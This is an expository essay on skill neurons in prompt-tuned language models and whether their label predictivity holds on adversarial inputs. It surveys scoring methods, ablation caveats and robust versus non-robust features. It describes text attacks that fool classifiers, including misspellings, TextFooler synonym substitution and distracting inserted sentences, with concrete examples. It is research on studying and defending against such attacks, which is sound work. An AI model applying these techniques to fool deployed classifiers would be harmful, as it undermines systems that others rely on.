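# Do neurons that predict the label on clean data still predict it on adversarial inputs?

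## The question and the background it needs

A skill neuron is a single unit inside a language model whose activity predicts the correct answer to a classification task, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. In RoBERTa, a widely used model for classifying text, they found a neuron that tends to be much more active on positive sentences from film reviews than on negative ones. They tested how well a single neuron predicts the label using only whether its activation is above or below its average. The best neuron is right on 91.6% of the sentences in SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, compared with 91.8% for the whole model.

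A negative review in SST-2 complains that "this clever idea is far less funny than the original". Changing "less" to "smaller" makes the English bad, but a person still reads a complaint. RoBERTa models trained on the task switch their answer from negative to positive. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu et al., 2021) lists this change among its examples of text that fools models. Does a neuron that predicts the label on clean data switch too? If its activation stays on the negative side, the right answer is still present inside the model and the error comes from somewhere else. If the activation crosses to the positive side, the changed word has disturbed a unit that used to carry the label.

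Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, studied this question in RoBERTa and a second model, T5. They found that T5's skill neurons on ordinary text were also among its most predictive neurons on altered text, while RoBERTa's were not. T5 was also somewhat harder to fool, so they suggest that a model's robustness may be related to how consistently it activates the relevant skill neurons. If robustness does depend on identifiable neurons, engineers could monitor those neurons for signs of an attack or look for ways to strengthen them.

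### Neurons in the feed-forward layer

RoBERTa and T5 are transformers, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two main parts. Self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. This network holds two-thirds of the layer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

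Write x for the vector at one position. The feed-forward network first computes

a = f(xKᵀ + b₁)

and then

FFN(x) = aV + b₂.

Here K and V are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. A neuron here means one entry of the hidden vector a. To compute the activation of neuron i, the network multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry in the i-th row of K, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies f. The result, aᵢ, sets how much of the i-th row of V is added to the layer's output. So each neuron has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines how it affects the output.

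The meaning of "neuron" varies between fields and within this one. Some researchers on language models use it for one coordinate of the vector x itself. In image models, the nearest equivalent is a channel or filter, which responds to one kind of pattern across the picture.

### Prompt tuning and the two models

The usual way to adapt a general language model to sort film reviews is to continue training all of its parameters. Prompt tuning instead freezes them and places a few extra vectors, called prompt tokens, in front of the text. Training adjusts only these vectors to help the model classify the reviews correctly, and they need not correspond to any words. Wang, Wen and colleagues used 127 prompt tokens. Each has 768 numbers in RoBERTa-base, so they trained fewer than 100,000 numbers and left more than 100 million frozen.

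RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words during its original training, and prompt tuning uses that ability to produce a label. The researchers put a blank in the input and train the prompt until the model fills the blank with "Positive" for positive reviews and "Negative" for negative ones.

The prompt also provides a consistent location to measure a neuron's activation. Reviews differ in length and wording, so no word in them is an obvious choice, but the prompt tokens are the same for every review. Although these tokens come before the review, self-attention carries information from the review back to them, so a neuron's activation there can reflect what the review says. The location makes a large difference. When Wang, Wen and colleagues took the average or maximum activation over the review's own tokens, as earlier researchers had done, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

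The evidence mostly suggests that these neurons' ability to predict the label comes from the model's original training, and that a trained prompt makes it much easier to detect rather than creating it. With random vectors in place of a trained prompt, the best neuron in RoBERTa still reached 78.1% accuracy on SST-2. In a copy of the network with random weights, the best neuron reached only 52.8%, barely above guessing.

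Frozen weights also make it easier to compare ordinary and altered text. If the researcher keeps the prompt the same too, only the text differs, so any change in a neuron's behaviour must come from the text.

RoBERTa has only an encoder, a stack of layers in which each position can use information from the positions before and after it. T5 has an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder turns the input into vectors, and the decoder uses them to generate an answer token by token, so a label in T5 is a piece of generated text. The measuring method needs activations at prompt tokens, which pass through T5's encoder but not its decoder. Ackermann and Ohmer therefore scored only the encoder's neurons, and "T5's skill neurons" refers only to neurons in that half of the model. They suspect that the decoder contains more predictive ones.

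### Adversarial text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong while people still answer correctly. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can add noise too faint to see. Edits to text are visible, and changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so attackers have found several other ways to keep the correct answer the same.

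An adversarial input can be made by misspelling a word. One SST-2 sentence praises a film whose primitive force "seems to bubble up" from the memory of its combatants. Models that had classified the sentence as positive classify it as negative when "bubble" is misspelt as "bybble". The attack that produces such examples finds the words that most affect the model's prediction, then alters them.

Attackers can also swap in synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built an attack called TextFooler that does this without access to the model's internals. It ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or that shift the sentence's meaning too far by an automatic measure,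 and tries the rest. It continues down the ranking until the model's answer changes. In one review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" was enough to fool a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. Against BERT, the transformer on which RoBERTa builds, the attack cut accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words.

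A third method leaves the original text unchanged and adds distracting text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) gave a model a paragraph about the Super Bowl and asked which quarterback had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. Jia and Liang stress that this failure is the opposite of the one in images. An image model, like a text model whose answer changes because of a typo, is too sensitive to differences that do not matter. The model that answered Jeff Dean was not sensitive enough, because it treated a sentence that merely shared words with the question as if it answered the question.

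The AdvGLUE benchmark contains all three kinds of example, along with others. Its examples come from applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Human annotators checked the automatically reworded examples. Accuracy on the benchmark is a measure of adversarial robustness, which is how much of its accuracy a model keeps under attack.

The checking is necessary because researchers dispute whether people still give the original answer. Jin and colleagues found that human judges gave the original and the altered film review the same label 92% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. These findings can both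 be true, because a word swap can change the meaning without changing the label. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" slightly changes what the review says, but the review stays hostile. The question about neurons only requires the label to stay the same, but an unchecked attack doesn't guarantee even that. If a rewording has turned a complaint into praise, a neuron that switches to predicting the positive label is working properly.

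### Four properties of a neuron

Four properties of neurons are easy to confuse, but in practice a neuron can have some without the others. A neuron is predictive if an observer could read the label from its activation. It is selective if it responds to some things and not to others. It is influential if the model's output depends on it, which researchers test by setting its activation to zero, or adding noise to it, and checking whether accuracy falls. It is stable if it keeps its role when the inputs change.

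"Selective" has two meanings here. Class selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class within a task, such as positive reviews, than to the rest. Task specificity is whether a neuron is predictive for one type of task, such as judging sentiment, but not for another, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. A neuron could be highly class-selective in both of these tasks and so specific to neither. When Wang, Wen and colleagues call skill neurons task-specific, they mean that similar tasks produce similar rankings of neurons. They also checked that the neurons do not simply react to emotive words. The words that most activate the top SST-2 neuron include "starters" and "village", which have no obvious connection to sentiment.

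Class selectivity is not the same as predictivity either. Suppose one neuron's activation is always very close to 1.02 on positive reviews and 1.00 on negative ones. It is hardly class-selective, yet a threshold at 1.01 separates the reviews perfectly. Suppose another neuron's activation is 10 on one in twenty positive reviews and zero on all other reviews. It is as class-selective as a neuron can be, because it responds to only one class, but with equal numbers of each class, a guess based on it would be right only 52.5% of the time.

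This difference probably explains part of a disagreement in the literature. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance in image networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) even found that removing class-selective channels from a fully trained ResNet-50, another image network, did less damage than removing random ones. Those channels were selective but had little influence. Wang, Wen and colleagues had found the reverse for their skill neurons, so they tried the older selectivity index on RoBERTa. Neurons with a high index mattered no more than random ones, while neurons with high predictivity mattered a good deal more.

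Even a neuron that predicts the label may not influence the model's output. In the formula for the feed-forward layer, a neuron's activation is computed before V is applied. If we set a skill neuron's row of V to zero, its activation still separates positive from negative reviews exactly as before, but nothing later in the model receives it. Ackermann and Ohmer raise a milder version of this possibility for altered text, where some single neurons predicted the label better than the model did.

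A neuron's influence can also be hard to measure. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which removing one neuron had a small effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on a particular class. Removing two neurons together often did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each separately. This suggests that neurons can substitute for one another, so a neuron may seem dispensable only because others can compensate for its removal.

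Stability is always relative to a particular change. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) tests it on a paraphrase-recognition task. It selects skill neurons under one version of the instructions and measures how far above chance a classifier built on them scores under another version. It then divides this by the score of neurons selected for the second version. The ratio stayed near 1 when the instructions or worked examples changed, but fell sharply when the words that the model had to output changed. Wang, Wen and colleagues had found more stability under a similar change. Their rankings of neurons had an average correlation of 0.87 across random choices of label words. The two methods select and test neurons differently, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that stability cannot be assumed. An adversarial rewording is a harder test than any of these changes,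 because an attack such as TextFooler keeps changing words until the model's answer flips.

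## How a neuron's predictivity is scored

A researcher must measure how well a neuron predicts the label on ordinary text before testing whether it still does so on altered text. Wang and colleagues treat each feed-forward neuron as a very simple classifier and rank the neurons by how often they give the right label.

### From activations to a ranking

Take a task with two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and a prompt already trained for it. Write a(N, p, x) for the activation of neuron N at prompt token p when the model reads text x. The threshold, or baseline, is the neuron's mean activation at that token over the n texts of the training set:

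base(N, p) = (1/n) Σ a(N, p, x).

The next step uses labelled texts from outside the training set. An activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of 1, and any other activation counts as a prediction of 0. The neuron's accuracy is the share of texts on which this prediction matches the label:

Acc(N, p) = (texts where prediction = label) / (all texts).

Some neurons are reliably less active on positive texts, so their accuracy is far below one half. An observer who knew this could read them the other way round and be right most of the time. The score therefore takes whichever reading works better:

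Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p)).

The neuron now has one score for every token of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues keep the highest. They repeat the whole procedure with five prompts, which they train from different random starting points and with the data in different orders, and average the five results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σ maxₚ Pred(N, p).

The maximum runs over the tokens of one prompt and the sum over the five prompts. The resulting average is the neuron's predictivity, and the neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons. There is no fixed cutoff, so each experiment uses as many top-ranked neurons as it requires. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. With five prompts of 127 tokens each, ranking these neurons requires computing more than 23 million accuracies.

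The table illustrates the arithmetic with an invented example of ten reviews. It gives one neuron's activations at two tokens of the same prompt. The baseline is 0.40 at token A and 1.50 at token B.

| Review | Label | Activation at A | Prediction at A | Activation at B | Prediction at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
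| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |

At token A, the prediction is right for every review except 5 and 9, so the accuracy and the score are both 0.8. At token B, it is right only for review 5, so the accuracy is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. If these were the prompt's only tokens, the neuron's score for this prompt would be 0.9. If its scores for the other four prompts were 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its predictivity would be 4.1 / 5 = 0.82.

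### What the design choices do

The baseline is an average that ignores the labels, so the method doesn't require training a classifier. Labels are used only to train the prompt and to choose the better token and the better direction. However, the mean doesn't always separate the classes well. If nine in ten training texts were positive, the mean would be close to the typical positive activation, and ordinary variation would put many positive texts below it. Balanced classes avoid this problem. *Skill Neuron*, the code that accompanies the method, includes a script that splits a three-label task into two-label tasks with balanced datasets.

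Reading activations at the prompt tokens avoids having to combine them across a review's words. An average over the words can dilute a signal that appears at only a few of them, and a maximum can depend on one odd word. Wang and colleagues leave the question of why the prompt helps as much as it does to later work. Taking the best prompt token also gave the neurons much higher scores on SST-2 than averaging over the prompt tokens.

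The scores were also much lower when they counted only neurons that are more active on positive text. They compare neurons that are less active on positive text to inhibitory neurons in the brain, which contribute to a function by damping activity. A simpler reason to include these neurons is that the choice of which class gets the number 1 is arbitrary, and swapping the two numbers turns an accuracy of 0.9 into 0.1 without changing anything in the model. Ackermann and Ohmer found that on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, all the predictive neurons were of the inhibitory kind, so a score that ignored them would have found no predictive neurons. But when both kinds count, a neuron whose accuracy moves from 0.9 on one dataset to 0.1 on another gets the same score on both, which hides the reversal.

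Averaging over five prompts favours neurons that are predictive with every prompt. A neuron that scores 0.95 with one prompt and 0.6 with the other four averages 0.67. Luck can still raise the score, since the best of 127 tokens on a small test set will look good by chance, but it adds little on SST-2, which has 13,470 held-out reviews.

Tasks with more than two labels need an extra step. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wang and colleagues split this into two questions, one separating "follows" from "contradicts" and the other separating neutral pairs from the rest. They score the neurons on each question, using the prompts trained on the full task, and take the top 50 for each to get 100 skill neurons. They do the same for a set of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. For two datasets of articles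 sorted by topic, they keep only two similar topics from each. They use business and sports from the 4 topics in AG News, and companies and athletes from the 14 in DBpedia.

### Results on seven tasks

The table below compares the best neuron in RoBERTa-base with the whole model after prompt tuning. One neuron is not enough for the two three-label tasks, MNLI and the tweets, so their figures come from a logistic regression classifier that receives the top neuron for each of the two questions. The last three columns show results from the same search without a trained prompt. All figures are percentages.

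| Task | Guessing | Whole model | Top neuron, trained prompt | Top neuron, hand-written prompt | Top neuron, random prompt | Random prompt and random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 50.0 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Tweets | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
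| QNLI | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

On the five two-label tasks, a single neuron's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the whole model's. Wang and colleagues describe the skill neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on all seven tasks, but the gap on the tweets is 14 points. The information about tweets may be spread over more neurons. In a separate experiment, they fixed 98% of the neurons in the upper nine layers at their baselines and let only the top 2% vary. The model still reached 69.0% on the tweets.

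In the columns without a trained prompt, the other two-label tasks add to the SST-2 evidence that the neurons come from the model's original training, but the three-label tasks give much weaker support. On MNLI, the best neurons beat guessing by only six or seven points. On the tweets, the trained network does no better than the random one. The random network's 48.3% did not vary over five trials, so its classifier probably gave every tweet the same answer.

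A second piece of evidence comes from models adapted in other ways. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers, and BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds. Neither method changes the neurons' weights. Wang and colleagues used prompts to find the neurons, then disturbed them in models adapted in these two ways. These models also lost much of their accuracy, so the neurons' importance does not depend on prompt tuning.

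The evidence for task specificity comes from comparing the neuron rankings for different tasks. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was clearly higher between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types, especially in the upper layers. If the skill neurons only encoded something general, such as parts of speech, the correlation should be about the same for any two tasks.

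### Predictive neurons that the model does not use

The main objection to this kind of score is that a predictive neuron may have no influence on the model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this is a practical problem when researchers rank neurons. The paper studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. Its "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a word's vector, but the argument also applies to feed-forward units.

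Researchers compared three ways of ranking neurons by how strongly they relate to a property such as tense. Two train a classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the vector of activations, and rank neurons by how much they help the probe. The third, called Probeless, uses no classifier and ranks neurons by how far their mean activation differs between values of the property. To test whether the model used the top-ranked neurons, the researchers shifted those neurons' activations towards the values typical of, say, the past tense, and counted how often the model's output changed as intended, such as from "makes" to "made". One of the probe methods, called Gaussian, was the best at finding small sets of neurons from which a classifier could read the property, but it did worse at finding neurons that changed the model's output. For English tense in an early layer, changing its 150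 top-ranked neurons produced the intended error in 26% of predictions, while changing Probeless's top 30 produced it in 38%.

One problem with the probes was that a trained classifier can memorise which words go with which label. Predictivity avoids this because it uses a fixed threshold on one neuron, which has no capacity to memorise. Like Probeless, it is computed directly from activation statistics, but the two can rank the same neuron very differently. If a neuron's activation differs between the classes by a small but reliable 0.02, its predictivity is near 100%, while Probeless would rank it near the bottom. A difference that small will barely affect the rest of the network unless the neuron's outgoing weights are very large, so the neuron could be predictive but unused.

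Wang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the skill neurons by adding random noise to neurons' activations, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. They disturbed a growing share of the neurons, first from the top of the ranking downwards and then in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further when they started with the skill neurons. Accuracy on the tweet sentiment task fell more when they disturbed the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB, which are also sentiment tasks, than when they disturbed the top neurons for other types of task. This makes it unlikely that the skill neurons are merely important for everything the model does.

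The noise test is good evidence that the skill neurons matter as a group. It is much weaker evidence about any one neuron, because a large group can contain many idle neurons that the test won't reveal as long as the others are in use. Wang and colleagues considered ranking neurons by the damage done when each one is disturbed, which would have addressed this problem directly, but testing tens of thousands of neurons one at a time would have taken too much computation.

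The size of the noise also matters, because the same noise swamps a neuron whose activation normally varies by 0.02 and hardly affects one that varies by 5. Ackermann and Ohmer had this problem when they compared models, since T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so they set the chosen neurons to zero instead. But if zeroing a neuron has no effect, that alone does not show that the model ignores it. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer without changing the model's output. Zeroing 50 of Probeless's top coordinates for Spanish gender caused errors in only 1% of predictions, whereas pushing the same number towards the other gender caused errors in 49%. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), setting neurons associated with particular languages to unusually low values clearly reduced performance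 on tasks, but setting them to zero did not.

Later research suggests that the objection applies in practice. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites work by Le and Li, who intervened directly on neurons that other researchers had identified by their preference for one language. The neurons scored close to zero on a measure of language-specific function.

### Decoder-only models

The original experiments covered a single encoder model. Most current language models are decoder-only, so each position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. A prompt placed before the text would therefore receive no information from it. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the prompt after the text. They trained 20 prompt tokens on Qwen 1.5, a decoder-only model with 1.8 billion parameters, and kept the model frozen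 as before.

They also replaced the accuracy score with a correlation. For each text they compute a number m, which can be a label or something else, such as the model's own error on that text. The neuron's score at a prompt token is the Pearson correlation between its activation a and m:

r = Σ (a − ā)(m − m̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (m − m̄)² ),

where ā and m̄ are the means over the texts. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and they select the neurons with the largest absolute values. This allows a search for neurons related to any measurable quantity, including ones with no natural dividing line.

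Zhao and colleagues call their method a strict generalisation of the earlier one, since m can be the class label. The two scores can still rank neurons differently. In the ten-review example, the correlation with the label is about 0.61 at token A and −0.80 at token B. If the activation for review 7 at token B were 12 instead of 2.2, the predictions and the predictivity would stay the same, but the correlation at that token would weaken to −0.42. Zhao and colleagues' formula also takes the largest correlation over the tokens before it takes the absolute value, so as written it would score the neuron with its original activations at 0.61 and miss the stronger negative correlation at token B.

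One experiment used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect whether models rely on shortcuts when judging if one sentence follows from another. In one such shortcut, lexical overlap, the model predicts that the second sentence follows because all its words appear in the first. Zhao and colleagues set m to record whether a pair tested this shortcut or a different one. Most neurons had correlations near zero, and only ten exceeded 0.43. These ten neurons distinguish which kind of shortcut a pair tests, which is different from predicting whether the second sentence follows.

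Another experiment used multiple-choice arithmetic and needed no labels, because m was the model's error on each question. The researchers examined the ten questions on which the neuron most strongly correlated with this error was least active. All ten were multiplications that could be solved from the last digit alone. For example, the answer to 56510 times 52373 must end in 0, which is enough to pick out 2959598230 from the choices. The neuron's activations differed clearly between questions that allowed this shortcut and those that did not. So a neuron can be informative because it reflects an accident of how the questions were written. Zhao and colleagues did not disturb any of the neurons to see whether the model relied on them, leaving that test to future work, so the objection about unused neurons applies fully to their results.

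In the later paper *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) rank neurons in LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2 by their estimated effect on the output. They calculate how the probability of the right answer would change as a neuron's activation rose in small steps from zero to its actual value, and add up the changes. They also shuffle the answer options so that lucky guesses count for less. They call neurons that raise the probability "good" and those that lower it "bad". A bad neuron is different from an inhibitory skill neuron, which is less active on positive text but may well help the model classify it.

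Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this at a much larger scale, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the versions by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. The product estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron took its value from the other version. It can be computed for all neurons at once, which avoids the amount of computation that had stopped Wang and colleagues.

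Han and colleagues then checked the estimates by swapping the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for a task. Accuracy on other tasks from the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks from other domains. This test gives stronger evidence than the noise test that a model uses the selected neurons, because it selects them by their estimated effects and replaces each activation with a realistic value. The results also support the claim that neurons specialise by type of task, in models hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa-base.

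Whether neurons appear specialised for a task can depend on how many are suppressed. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), suppressing the top 1% of neurons for one task reduced performance to nearly zero on every task, probably because the selection included neurons that all tasks rely on. Suppressing only the top 0.3% confined the damage to the intended task in some cases, such as mathematical word problems and translation in GPT-OSS-20B.

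## What an attack can do to a predictive neuron

Suppose a neuron predicts the right label for 90% of ordinary film reviews, and a researcher tests it again on reviews that an attacker has altered. If its accuracy is still well above 50%, say 85%, the neuron has kept the label. If its accuracy is near 50%, it has lost the label and predicts no better than chance. If its accuracy is well below 50%, say 8%, it has reversed, and is now active mostly on negative reviews instead of positive ones. The same terms apply to an inhibitory neuron, which is less active on positive text, once we subtract both of its accuracies from 100%.

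An attack does not change the weights that carry a neuron's activation to later layers. If the model relies on a neuron that still predicts the label, that neuron therefore keeps pushing it towards the right answer. A neuron that no longer predicts the label stops helping, and one whose relationship with the label has reversed pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Predictivity doesn't distinguish a neuron that still predicts the label from one that now predicts the opposite label, because it counts prediction in either direction. The outcomes above have scores of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.92, so the reversed neuron scores highest. An observer who has the labels of the altered reviews can correct for the reversal, but the model cannot.

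A neuron can also stop predicting the label because an attack shifts its activations relative to a fixed baseline. Ackermann and Ohmer calculated each neuron's baseline on clean data and used the same baseline for adversarial data. If an attack raised a neuron's activation by the same amount on every review, the positive and negative reviews would be as far apart as before, but all of them might lie above the baseline. The neuron would then predict "positive" every time, and with balanced labels its accuracy would be exactly one half. So an accuracy near one half shows that the clean-data baseline no longer works, but the activation may still contain information about the label.

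### A neuron that reverses completely

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification task in which the effect of an attack is easy to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

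One neuron, A, has an activation equal to the average of the 10,000 weak features. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so A has the wrong sign only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, and it is right 99.87% of the time. A second neuron, B, has an activation equal to the strong feature, so it is right 95% of the time. Both neurons have a baseline of zero because the two labels are equally common.

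An attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount toward the wrong label. The mean of A's activation becomes −0.03y, and A is right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign, and B is still right 95% of the time. The table also includes weaker attacks.

| Shift of each feature | Accuracy of A | Predictivity of A | Accuracy of B |
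|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 95% |

The strongest attack moves neuron A from first place to last in accuracy. A ranks first in predictivity both before and after the attack, and the two predictivity rankings agree perfectly, even though a model that followed A would have gone from almost always right to almost always wrong. Predictivity is also a misleading measure of how much harm the attack does, since a shift of 0.03 lowers A's predictivity to chance and a shift of 0.06 restores it.

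Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the problem in this task, even by combining the two neurons. On some inputs, the strong feature and the weak features indicate different labels. In clean data, the strong feature is wrong in nearly all of these cases, so an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features. After the attack, inputs that look the same come from the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, so following the weak features gives the wrong answer. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under this attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

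Ordinary training optimizes only clean accuracy, so the classifier comes to rely heavily on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues show this for a linear classifier with slightly larger η, which reaches more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked inputs, gives 95% on both. They found something similar on real images of handwritten digits, where a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them.

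### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this idea into a general account of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron's activation at a given prompt token is a feature in this sense. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

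E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In the toy task, A is useful with ρ = 0.95, but the attack lowers the same average to −0.95. B is slightly less useful, with ρ = 0.90, but robustly useful with γ = 0.84.

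If a feature is negatively correlated with the label, these definitions count −f as the useful feature, which has the same effect as taking the larger of two accuracies. But they keep the sign fixed under attack, so a feature whose correlation reverses is non-robust. If predictivity followed this rule, we would choose the direction on clean data and keep it for adversarial data, and A's score under the strongest attack would be 0.13% instead of 99.87%.

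In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain features like A. They took training photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and altered each one very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then labeled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. It was right on 63.3% of the test photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the normal way.

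In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so that all the dogs might become cats. A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained on it still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also help to classify ordinary photographs. A highly predictive neuron can therefore depend on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse, and its score on clean data does not show whether it does.

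These patterns may make sense to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but distinctive parts of objects that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every attack works through such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling experiments and then looked for attacks that work differently. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and gave them images altered to fool the original. If the copies' outputs also moved towards the wrong class, the attack had probably changed features that all the networks had learned from the data. If the copies' outputs hardly changed, the attack had exploited what they call a bug, a weakness specific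 to the original's weights. Weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features.

Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues made images that fooled one network but not its copies, small random crops, flips and rotations restored the right answer in about 86% of cases, while ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong answer about 95% of the time. A bug might therefore reverse a neuron in one network without affecting a neuron with the same role in another.

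All of these experiments used images. The definitions also apply to text if the allowed changes are misspellings, synonym swaps and added sentences, but the results may not, because an attacker cannot change every word by a tiny amount.

### How a neuron's accuracy depends on the model's

Even without knowing how an attack works, it is possible to calculate what should happen to a neuron that simply goes along with the model's answer. Take a task with two labels. Let A now stand for the model's accuracy, and let q be the probability that the neuron's prediction agrees with the model's output. Assume that q is the same whether the output is right or wrong. The neuron is right when it agrees with a right output or disagrees with a wrong one, so

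Acc = qA + (1 − q)(1 − A),

which rearranges to

Acc − 1/2 = 2(A − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

With q = 0.9, a model accuracy of 0.90 gives a neuron accuracy of 0.82. If an attack lowers the model's accuracy to 0.45, the neuron's accuracy falls to 0.46, even though the neuron agrees with the model as often as before. When the model's accuracy is 0.5, every neuron of this kind also has an accuracy of 0.5.

Part of any link between robustness and overlapping skill neurons therefore follows from accuracy alone. If an attack reduces one model's accuracy to chance but leaves another's well above it, neurons that track the output will stop predicting the label in the first model and still predict it to some extent in the second. This would happen even if those neurons did nothing to protect the second model.

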